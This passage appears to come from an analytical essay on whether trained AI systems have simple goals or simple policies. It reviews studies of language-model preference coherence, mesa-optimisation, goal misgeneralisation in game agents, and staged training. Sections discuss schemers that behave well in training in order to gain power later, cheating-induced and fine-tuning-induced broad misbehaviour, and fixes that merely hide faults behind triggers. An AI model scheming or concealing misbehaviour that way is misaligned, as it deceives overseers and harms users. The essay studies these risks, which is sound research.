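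Another objection to the third premise is that goals don't have to match the world in the way beliefs do. An agent with wrong beliefs will make mistakes, which puts pressure on its beliefs to become accurate, but there is no comparable pressure on its goals. An agent could therefore understand physics in a few equations and still want something that takes thousands of pages to describe. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that nearly any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. Ngo accepts it, but points out that it concerns which agents are possible, not which are likely.

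He answers the objection in two ways. First, he argues that goals and beliefs aren't cleanly separate. Wanting money to travel is much like believing that money would be useful for travel, and even a final goal resembles a belief that achieving it would be good. Second, he argues that an agent with many conflicting goals will struggle to act effectively unless it has a way to settle the conflicts. An agent that pursues its goals hard will also keep running into cases its concepts don't cover, and deciding each one arbitrarily would make its goals much larger.

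The second answer is better, but it mostly supports the claim that capable agents come to have consistent goals, rather than simple ones. The traveller with a fixed price for each of ten thousand towns never has a conflict to settle, yet her goals are still very complex. Ngo observes that some moral philosophers deal with hard cases by accepting the strange conclusions of a simple theory, while others add exceptions to a complicated one. Either approach can lead to a consistent set of views.

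Ngo's own strongest objection is that agents themselves will resist the drift toward simple goals. An agent that wants many things has a reason to stop its goals from shrinking to one, because it would get less of what it wants now if they did. It might even accept being less intelligent to prevent this.

Yudkowsky, whose ideas the argument restates, doesn't seem to rely on its conclusion either. When someone asked how likely a misaligned superintelligence was to care mainly about tiny molecular patterns, he guessed one chance in four, and said the true odds might differ by a factor of ten or even a hundred. He added that it wouldn't shock him if such systems had far more complicated goals than humans do, and he described two ways this might happen. Training might produce internal preferences much faster than evolution did, and many of them might survive the system's reflection, though he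 thought their survival much less likely than their rapid formation. Alternatively, detailed noise might appear in the system's first attempt at reflection and then become permanent. He had a separate reason for guessing that the patterns would be tiny, which was that an agent that scores one point per object scores most by making each object as small as it can.

These arguments leave a wide range of possibilities, so it would help to look at the goals of existing AI systems. A commenter on the 2023 essay distinguished having simple goals from being consistent, a distinction that matters for any such test. A large language model probably won't behave as if it had a simple, narrowly focused utility function, because it is trained on an extremely broad range of text. But it might still be consistent, in that what it does in one context doesn't defeat what it does in another.

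### Asking language models what they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function could describe the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and made it choose one. Models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question repeatedly in both orders and used the pooled answers to estimate the probability of the model choosing each outcome.

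They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a quantity that varies randomly around an average. If outcomes x and y have average utilities μ(x) and μ(y) and variances σ²(x) and σ²(y), then

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ gives the probability that a standard normal (bell-curve) variable falls below a certain value. If the parrot has an average utility of 1.0, another outcome has 0.4, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot Φ(0.6), or 73 per cent, of the time. Mazeika and colleagues call a model's preferences more "coherent" the better this formula predicts its choices.

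On this measure, larger and more capable models did better. The researchers checked sets of three outcomes for circular preferences. Coin tosses would produce these in a quarter of the sets, but the largest models produced them in under 1 per cent. As capability rose, the utilities of gambles also came closer to the average utility of their possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

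This is evidence of consistency, and counting bits shows how much this consistency helps an observer. There are 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, so listing an arbitrary answer for each pair takes 124,750 bits. If the answers contain no cycles, a ranking of the outcomes is enough, and an arbitrary ranking of 500 outcomes takes about 3,800 bits. Consistency therefore makes the description about 33 times shorter.

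But the method works equally well for any ranking. It gives each outcome two free numbers, so a model trained to choose by a random ordering of the 500 outcomes would get an excellent fit. A model that always chose the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet would also have no cycles, although the test with gambles should detect it. *Utility Engineering* therefore measures how well some utility function fits a model's choices, but not how long that function is.

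Two of its other results bear more directly on how long a description of the goals would be. When outcomes differed only in quantity, such as the number of lives saved in a country, the utilities often closely followed the curve U(N) = a ln N + b. Where they did, two numbers, a and b, are enough to estimate the utility of any quantity of a good. On this curve, going from 1 to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. An agent that scored one point for each object, as in Ngo's argument, would value the second step ten times as much as the first. These preferences have a short description in this one respect, but they don't have the form that Ngo's second premise predicts.

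The researchers also found that a weighted sum of a model's internal activity could predict its utilities, and that this worked better in larger models. That suggests the utilities are fairly directly related to the model's own concepts. But in a large model, the sum needs a weight for each of thousands of numbers, so specifying it may take more information than listing 500 utilities.

### Later tests of the same preferences

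Researchers have since repeated parts of this work on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, in each of four areas: religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting, and never less than 88.9 per cent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that models mostly satisfied the axioms it tested. Its index of transitivity ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen 3 model to 1.000 for the larger Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's leading models. However, all but one of the open-weight models tended to pick the first option on the list.

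*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that more capable models had fewer cycles in choices involving questions from Quora, with a correlation of −0.67. But a model can easily produce cycles by often picking the first option, regardless of what it is. Without the models most biased in this way, the correlation was −0.60 across 14 models, though the rank correlation was −0.43 and no longer statistically significant. In choices among professional tasks, excluding those models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Part of the apparent gain in consistency may therefore arise because more capable models read both options before answering.

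The fit could also hide a model's use of several rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings predict a model's repeated choices better than one does. Suppose a model uses each of three rankings a third of the time: apple, bread, cheese; bread, cheese, apple; and cheese, apple, bread. It will choose apple over bread two times in three, bread over cheese two times in three, and cheese over apple two times in three. Each ranking is consistent, but the pooled choices form a cycle that no single utility function can fit. An observer needs another 3,800 bits to describe each additional arbitrary ranking of 500 outcomes. Over 100,000 answers, the extra ranking is worth including if it reduces the description of each answer by about 0.04 bits on average.

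*Incoherent Values?* (2026) has the test most relevant to simplicity. It took some of the statements from Mazeika and colleagues and made the important feature in them stronger or weaker. For example, a model that would rather save ten people than receive a prize shouldn't choose the prize when the ten become twenty. One short rule covers every case if the model's preference for saving people rises steadily with their number, but the utility function needs extra bits to describe any dip along the way, even if the ranking contains no cycles. The figures are the share of cases in which three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed a strict version of this test.

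| GPT-5.4 version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped models of every size, which fits the 2021 claim's restriction to agents that have time to think. Increasing size didn't help as consistently, since the middle model did better than the largest. Even in the best result, about a quarter of cases had a preference that didn't follow the feature that was supposed to matter.

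A utility function may also describe a model's answers to questions without describing what it will do for a reward. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports that the same models answered consistently, but the outcomes they ranked highly failed to work as incentives. If this is right, the utilities help describe how the models answer a certain kind of question, which is closer to describing a policy than a goal.

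Models look less consistent when they are asked for numbers instead of choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a described person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the answers, and the discrepancies were large. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so this isn't direct evidence against the models having consistent goals. But it does show that a model can rank things consistently in one task and be inconsistent about amounts in another.

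### Errors that don't repeat

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached consistency through mistakes. They asked whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or by doing something different and pointless each time. They split a system's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the system's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance as a share of the total error. This differs from coherence in the sense of maximising one expected utility. The table uses invented answers to a question whose correct answer is 10.

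| Four answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 11, 13, 11, 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 9.9, 10.1, 9.9, 10.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. They collected at least 30 answers per question on tests of science and general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and adapted the split to each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Because harder questions need longer reasoning, the researchers also divided the answers to each question into those with more and less reasoning than usual. Answers with more reasoning were about as accurate as those with less, but their errors varied more.

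Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they became somewhat less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by moving downhill step by step. When run on their own predictions, larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

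That experiment also shows why error-incoherence doesn't measure simplicity. Every network imitated the pursuit of the same very simple goal, yet error-incoherence still rose with network size. Conversely, a system that always applied the traveller's ten thousand prices when its makers wanted a different list would make the same errors every time, so its error-incoherence would be zero even though its goal would fill many pages.

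### What critics made of the result

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the usual sense. As in the last row of the table, a system that almost never makes mistakes can score 100 per cent if its few mistakes are scattered. Such a system could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A rock, which always does the same thing, would count as perfectly coherent. The critique adds that in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew, and that the small networks in the downhill experiment missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal.

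One of the researchers agreed with some of this and replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. They hadn't studied how rarely a model errs, or whether its errors within one long attempt fit together. The second question matters a great deal for goals, because an agent might make a different plan on each attempt and carry out every plan single-mindedly, and the measure would count that as incoherence. The researchers have since revised the paper to use the term "error-incoherence".

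Other critics questioned the result about reasoning length. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short chain of plausible reasoning can lead to only a few answers, while a long one can lead to more. Answers after long reasoning would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single figure combines at least three kinds of failure, which have different causes and remedies.

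Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt that AI systems will become consistent maximisers. Systems that steadily optimise a fixed quantity are extremely rare among all the ways a system's state could change over time. The critique responds that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet developers routinely train them. This seems to refute an argument from rarity alone. The outcome depends on which systems training selects, and AI companies are working hard to train systems that stay on course through long tasks.

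The finding still helps with prediction. When a system's errors are mostly variance, attributing a different goal to it won't help an observer predict its next mistake. The observer would do better to assume that the system has the intended goal but plans unreliably. Averaging several attempts removes much of the variance. If bias² and variance are both 4, averaging four independent answers reduces the variance to 1 and error-incoherence from 50 to 20 per cent. But a system acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because many actions can't be undone.

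One survey in the study came closer to asking about simple goals. One group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence. Another group ranked them by coherence, judging how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behaviour, how well that behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how little they undermined themselves. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. A commenter noted that the first two criteria bring to mind an agent that wants one definite thing, which would explain why a thermostat can seem more coherent than Google. On that reading, people judged that more capable agents have more complicated goals. However, nobody checked these impressions against behaviour.

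To measure how simple an AI system's goals are, researchers would need to analyze data like those of Mazeika and colleagues differently. They could limit the utility function to a few hundred bits, enough for perhaps a dozen features, such as lives saved or money gained, and a weight for each, instead of fitting a separate utility to each of 500 outcomes. They could then test how well it predicts choices between new outcomes, and compare it with an equally short list of rules about how the model answers. If the utility function predicted choices better than the rules did, and took fewer bits to reach the same accuracy for more capable models, that would be direct evidence for simple goals.

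## How trained networks generalise to new conditions

Developers would like to predict what a system will do in a new situation from how they trained it. Training scores a network only on its behaviour during training, and a vast number of different networks would score equally well. Which of them training produces depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the same data. Many researchers think this bias favours simple solutions, but they disagree about whether it makes a network's goals simple or its behaviour simple.

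### When a short program contains a search

One argument for expecting trained networks to have goals starts from a bias towards simple policies. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that must get through one long, complicated maze. A list of every turn would be long, while a program that can find a path through any maze is fairly short. If training favours short programs, it may produce a network that can solve every maze, even though it was trained on only one. With the invented figures from the earlier maze calculation, this would require a maze with more than 60 junctions.

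Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimiser" for a network that searches through possible plans for ones that score well by an objective it represents internally. Such a network has a simple policy that consists of a planner and a goal. If training usually produced networks like this, an observer whose prior favoured simple policies would still end up predicting behaviour from goals.

Their other main argument depends on how varied the network's tasks are. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the network will face N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Training can spend f(x) of its bits on giving the network the ability to do x bits of searching for itself. It spreads the rest over the N situations, so each situation gets

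(P − f(x)) / N + x

The network can focus all its own search on its current situation, while training has to cover every situation. The table uses invented figures, with P = 1,000 and f(x) = x².

| Kinds of situation | Best amount of search, x | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| 60 | 30 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

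With two kinds of situation, search hardly helps. With 60, it does nearly all the work.

Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, and they give several reasons why training might not produce a search. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that learns only this game does not need to search. A preference for fast programs also makes search less likely, because a network can save time by using heuristics that training has already worked out. Finally, training improves a network in small steps. If a search procedure is useless until most of its parts are in place, small improvements might never lead to it.

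In 2019, some researchers thought that many networks were probably collections of well-tuned heuristics, because developers spent far more computation on training a network than on running it. Developers have since built language models that reason at length before they answer, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. The argument that networks perform search is therefore somewhat stronger for these models than for the networks of 2019.

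### Habits can be compact too

In later online discussions, supporters of this argument claimed that a preference for compact programs practically rules out a large collection of habits that different situations activate, because a search with a simple goal would do the same job in less space. Critics accepted that training favours compact programs, but pointed out that a network can compress its habits too.

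For example, a player of chess and football doesn't have to store a separate aim for every position and every match. The player could use a short procedure to derive a suitable aim from the game in progress, such as checkmate or a shot at goal, and would then still need to search for good moves. The procedure would tend to produce aims like those that earned rewards in similar situations during training.

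A chess player can be described as having the goal of winning, or as following a procedure that produces the aim of checkmate whenever there is a chessboard. These descriptions can lead to different predictions, though one supporter thought they differed only in wording, because checkmate is what winning means in chess. If somebody changes the rules so that giving checkmate loses, and tells the player, a player whose goal is to win will avoid giving checkmate, while a player who follows the procedure will go on attacking the king.

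The critics also doubted that a network could search all the time. Outside very small mazes, searching through possible actions takes too long. A single pass through a typical network has a fixed number of layers and no loops, so the network can't keep searching until it finds a good answer. A network could save time by storing solutions to common problems, but then it would behave more like a collection of habits. A language model that writes out its reasoning can get around the lack of loops by making many passes, though reusing stored solutions would still save time.

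The supporters then explained that they expected a general problem-solving routine that accepts many goals and uses stored solutions and heuristics to save effort, rather than a crude search through all possible actions. One critic replied that this was roughly what he had meant by habits that depend on the situation. The two sides still disagreed about whether compactness leads to one fixed goal. Another participant expected a search with a simple goal only in systems trained on a very wide range of tasks, which fits the table above.

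### Whether a network has a place for its goal

In debates about AI risk, a schemer is an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later for some purpose of its own. In his report *Scheming AIs*, AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examines an argument that a preference for simplicity would make schemers more likely. As in Ngo's compression argument, many different goals could motivate a schemer, so training can produce one with a very simple goal. A system that does well because it shares its developers' goal needs that particular goal, which may be complicated.

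The argument usually assumes that a system has a world-model, a planner and a "goal slot", and that schemers differ from other systems only in what the slot contains. The goal-belief prior divides an agent in the same way.

Carlsmith thinks the saving from a simpler goal is probably tiny. He considers a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. If at most one per cent of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most a million parameters on average. But a schemer can't save those parameters, because it has to understand honesty to appear honest. It saves only the difference in parameters between pointing its planner at honesty and pointing it at something simpler. Even if the model had 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label could pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal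 would save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith is most convinced by the explanation that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses that earn more reward. On that explanation, another 50 parameters would make almost no difference to a model of this size. But under the usual simplicity prior, a goal that is 50 bits shorter starts out about 10^15 times as probable. The estimate is therefore inconclusive without evidence about how strongly training favours short descriptions.

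Carlsmith also notes that a schemer has to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect, and that this reasoning may take extra parameters. The argument predicts that if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up with that goal, even if hydrogen had played no part in its training. Carlsmith finds this implausible, partly because he doubts that an observer can ignore the path training takes from one network to the next.

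Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the idea of a goal slot, a separate part of a network that could hold any goal. A planner that could switch to any goal would have to store information irrelevant to its current one, and couldn't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. They observe that developers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by joining separately trained modules. They therefore expect training to produce heuristics that activate in different contexts, and regard a goal as people's summary of the resulting behaviour. On this view, any bias towards simplicity applies to the whole function from inputs to outputs, so there is no separate goal to simplify.

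Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit goal inside a system may reveal little about what the system does. Suppose a hospital system uses a language model to generate several plans for an operation, and a second network picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The chosen plan depends heavily on which plans the language model tends to generate. If the system considers vastly more plans, they expect it to find ones that exploit errors in the second network, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate, rather than a clever way of preventing lawsuits. Someone who saw the goal "avoid lawsuits" in the code and assumed the system was a competent planner would therefore predict its behaviour wrongly.

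An observer can still use goals to predict such a network, since a goal may be the shortest accurate summary of many heuristics. But the objection weakens one reason for preferring the goal-belief prior, which does not count the planner's length. If training has to build the planner too, the planner's length counts against every goal-based description, as it did under the policy prior in the maze calculation.

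Belrose and Pope mainly criticise the related argument that training will probably produce schemers because there are more kinds of schemer than of other systems. They compare it with arguing that a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two four-digit numbers won't learn to add, because almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong. Trained networks do learn to add, so training doesn't choose at random among all the functions that fit the training data. Several commenters replied that a sensible version of the argument would weight each possibility by its simplicity, which would imply that networks learn to add. That seems right, but applying the weighted version requires knowing what is simple for a network.

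### Which functions networks find simple

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) examined very small networks with seven binary inputs and one output. The researchers set the networks' parameters at random and looked at which functions the networks computed. Every function that came up often was simple.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees et al., 2023) tests whether this bias explains why networks generalise, by making it stronger or weaker. The networks learned functions of seven binary inputs, which have 2^7 = 128 combinations. A function gives a binary output for each combination, so there are 2^128 functions (about 3 × 10^38). The networks were trained on 64 of the combinations and tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one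 of them at random does no better than chance on the test.

To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and calculated how far a standard compression method could shorten it. They then set the parameters at random 100 million times. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, and it fell more steeply when the random parameters had a narrower spread.

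How steeply probability falls with complexity matters because each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions. If each extra bit also halves the probability of a single function, the two effects cancel, and simple functions as a group are about as probable as complex ones. If a function's probability instead halves only with every two extra bits, all the functions of 100 bits together are about 34 million times as probable as all those of 50 bits.

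The experiments were consistent with this reasoning. When the target function was simple, networks with the strong bias made far fewer test errors than networks with the weaker bias, even though the weaker bias still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Both kinds did badly on very complex functions. Across 1,000 training runs for each of three target functions, the strongly biased networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the others typically learned a more complex one.

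Mingard and colleagues also report that, among functions that fit the training data, ordinary training finds each one about as often as random sampling of parameters does. This suggests that most of the bias comes from how parameters determine functions, and little from the step-by-step training procedure. If the same is true of larger networks, the path of training may matter less than Carlsmith fears. But evidence from agents trained in stages suggests that the path does matter.

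A function from inputs to outputs is a policy, so these results directly support the policy prior, at least for tiny networks. They are much weaker evidence about goals. The compression method used to measure complexity mainly detects repeated patterns. An agent that plans its way through many mazes may turn left and right with no obvious repetition, even though a short program could produce all its turns. A bias towards short programs could favour such an agent, but a bias towards repetitive outputs would work against it. Mingard and colleagues note that other measures of complexity give similar results, but with only seven inputs, any difference between the two biases would be hard to see.

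### Agents that learned to go to the old place

Experiments on game-playing agents show what this bias can lead to when the situation changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. The games kept generating new levels, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorising a few. The researchers then changed one feature of the games.

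| Agent | During training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | The coin is always at the far right | The coin can be anywhere | Generally ignored the coin and went to the far right |
| Cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Ignored the cheese and went to the corner |
| Line | The target is a yellow diagonal line | There is a yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials |
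| Chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The figure for the gem leaves out trials in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach it. The agents got rewards only for the coin, the cheese, the yellow line or opening chests, not for what they pursued in these tests. Keys were useful only for opening chests, yet the agent rewarded for doing so sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of the keys it was carrying.

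The agents kept their skills. The coin agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, and the cheese agent still found its way through unfamiliar mazes. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from cases where an agent stops doing anything sensible. The 2026 lemma about ambiguous training allows for this outcome, because going to the usual place earned full reward in training.

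An observer could have predicted some of this behaviour from either prior. An observer who assumed that the agents had simple goals would have expected them to remain skilful in new levels, but couldn't have told from the training whether the coin agent's goal was the coin or the right-hand end. An observer who assumed a simple policy might have guessed "keep going right and get past whatever is in the way", which was the better guess for this agent.

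Another test supported the same guess. The researchers replaced the wall at the end of the level with one that the agent could walk through. If its goal had been to reach the wall, it should have stopped there, but it kept going right in all 114 trials. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall. So two parts of the same system, trained together on the same games, had learned different substitutes for the coin.

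A goal-based description fits the cheese agent better, because the route to the corner often includes detours. The goal "reach the top right corner", combined with a planner, predicts its behaviour in both training and the test. The researchers checked this kind of judgement in a small grid world, where they could calculate how well each description explained an agent's movements. The goal-based description had a probability of 0.9999 for an agent that reliably went to the old location, and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

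The coin agent went after the coin far more often when just 2 per cent of its training levels had the coin in a random place. A commenter on the essay by Belrose and Pope took this as evidence that training favours simplicity. Countless strange rules would fit those levels without leading the agent to coins elsewhere, but they all seem more complicated than "get the coin". A rough calculation supports the commenter. If training had 10,000 levels, a rule such as "go right, except in these 200" would need about 1,400 bits just to list the exceptions.

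Counterexamples helped less in the mazes. When the researchers placed the cheese randomly within a region around the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In a small region, the cheese is always near the corner, so the agent loses little reward by heading there. An observer therefore needs to know whether the simple rule made mistakes in training and how much reward the agent lost through them.

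Belrose and Pope discuss a similar question about frogs, which snap at flies but also at other small dark dots. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that natural selection could not settle which of the two a frog was aiming at. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact to settle, because goals are only people's summaries of behaviour. Even if they are right, an observer still has to predict whether the frog will snap at a pellet. Moving the coin clearly showed what the coin agent would do in the equivalent case.

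### Training on two goals in turn

The coin and cheese agents each learned one task, but developers usually train language models in several stages with different aims. Brown and Young (2026) studied a simple version of this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many then went through a second stage of training with a different object. Some of the mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

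The researchers trained 298 agents in this way. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. The 24 possible objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to reach, made 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 rounds with every pair.

The agents mostly made consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in their training required this. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, much like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices between pairs left out of the calculation. The predictions were correct in 89.7 per cent of cases, excluding near ties. Brown and Young call this coherence, but it means only that one set of scores fits an agent's choices, with some randomness allowed.

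The agents' choices also depended on their whole training history. They still valued features from the first stage after the second stage had stopped rewarding those features. If the objects in the two stages shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and the second stage's new feature less, than they otherwise would have.

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It simulates training on ten numbers instead of the 4.8 million parameters in the network. Each number gives the value of one colour or shape, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. When the object is alone in a maze, the chance that the agent reaches it is

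e^v / (1 + e^v)

In each simulated stage, the method raises the values of the target's features until the target as a whole reaches a fixed value. The next stage starts from those feature values. In the simplest case, where all features are equally easy to learn, the target's colour and shape each gain half of the missing value. The table shows what happens if all values start at zero and the target must reach 2.

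| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the red ring is already worth 1 at the start of its stage because the agent has learned to value red. This is only 1 short of the full value, so red and ring each gain 0.5. If this agent later has to choose between a blue cross and a blue ring, it should prefer the cross, although it was most recently trained on a ring. It should choose the cross in about 62 per cent of the rounds where it reaches one of them.

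Networks learn some features more easily than others, so the full method estimates how readily the network learns each feature and how much training on one affects the others. Crosses are the most noticeable feature and black is the least, probably because the maze walls are also black. By these estimates, training on a red cross adds about twice as much value to the cross shape as to red, while training on a red diamond adds more to red than to the diamond shape. Consistent with these estimates, the agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, and the one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red things.

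Counting words would not have predicted this difference, because "get crosses" and "get red things" are about equally short. Shape does not always matter more than colour in mazes either, since the agent in Langosco and colleagues' experiment preferred a yellow gem to a red line. A useful measure of simplicity has to reflect what a particular network learns easily from the images it receives.

Brown and Young compared their method with a version that ignored the order of the stages and one that used only the last stage. The figures show how often each method predicted the preferred object, again excluding near ties.

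| Method | All outcomes | Leaving out rounds where the agent reached neither |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Order ignored | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Last stage only | 77.3% | 71.7% |

The earlier stage clearly matters, but the order of the stages adds little on average. On the error measure Brown and Young used for fitting, equal guesses scored 0.368 and the full method scored 0.151. No method that adds up feature values could score below 0.125, so a much lower error would require a different kind of model. The method also predicted agents with two stages of training fairly well when fitted only to agents with one.

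The description is very short for what it predicts. The full method uses 57 numbers for all 298 agents. With these, an observer can predict an agent's behaviour on all 276 pairs from the names of its training objects, which take fewer than seven bits for an agent with two stages and no distractors. This is the best evidence here that simple goals can predict trained agents in new situations, though the observer also has to know how the agents were trained.

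But it doesn't show that the agents plan. "Head for whichever object has the higher score" is also a short policy, and the mazes were only eight squares wide with few walls. To distinguish planning from this policy, researchers would need a test in which heading straight for the preferred object prevents the agent from reaching it. Brown and Young also used only one type of network, one environment and one training run for each sequence, so their estimates of what is noticeable may not apply to other systems.

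### When a narrow fault spreads

Narrow training can also change how a language model behaves in situations that seem unrelated. Brown and Young cite a January 2026 *Nature* paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave broadly. They also cite a 2025 study in which models learned to cheat on harmless tasks and then misbehaved in other ways.

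Simplicity may explain why a network trained on a narrow task sometimes generalises broadly. Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on thousands of answers about car repair, all wrong in ways that would harm the customer. The rules "give harmful advice about cars" and "give harmful advice" both fit these answers, but the second is shorter because it has no condition about the subject. If that condition takes five bits, a simplicity prior makes the broad rule 32 times as probable as the narrow one. However, the assistant gave good advice on other subjects before fine-tuning, and the shortest change to an existing model may not lead to the rule with the shortest description.

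Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. Belrose and Pope count this bias as evidence against scheming, since a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. The bias could also make a fault spread, because an assistant that gives bad advice only about cars has to change its behaviour just as sharply at the boundary between cars and everything else.

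Researchers could measure simplicity directly by training one copy of the assistant to give harmful advice on every subject and another to give it only about cars. They would then compare how far the parameters have to move before each copy performs equally well on the car answers. If the broad fault needs a smaller change, it is simpler in a sense close to the one Carlsmith prefers, which counts the parameters an algorithm uses.

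That would explain why the fault spreads, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant has acquired a goal. "Give harmful advice" is a simple policy, and "harm the customer" is a simple goal. Both predict bad advice about medicine as well as cars. Their predictions differ if a customer says he will do the opposite of whatever the assistant recommends. An assistant with the policy will still recommend something harmful, so the customer will be safe, whereas an assistant with the goal will give good advice if it believes him, because doing the opposite would harm him.

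Tests like this one also have to vary the setting. Brown and Young cite a 2026 paper by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, which found that common remedies can hide broad misbehaviour behind triggers in the context. If the company adds good answers on other subjects, the assistant may learn to behave well only in conversations that resemble those examples. A tester who asks ordinary questions could then conclude that the fault is gone. A customer who writes in the format of the car-repair answers would still get harmful advice.

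## Models that weigh or combine the two descriptions

Someone testing the car-repair assistant can predict its answers both by supposing it has a policy of giving harmful advice and by supposing it has the goal of harming customers. The tester can then shift confidence from one description to the other as the answers come in.

The proponent of the 2021 claim eventually came close to this view, and suggested loosely mixing the two priors, with simple policies as the first approximation. The proponent thought it would be better still to combine them more closely, with the agent learning a model of its world and using it to optimise a policy. Nobody in the exchange wrote a formula for either proposal, but other researchers have worked on both.

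### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, show how to calculate the weights in a loose mixture. They use "device" for a system that an observer describes directly by its responses to inputs, and "agent" for one that the observer describes by the function it optimises. The observer starts with a set of device hypotheses and a set of agent hypotheses, and gives each set a prior probability of one half. Bayes' rule then gives

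P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

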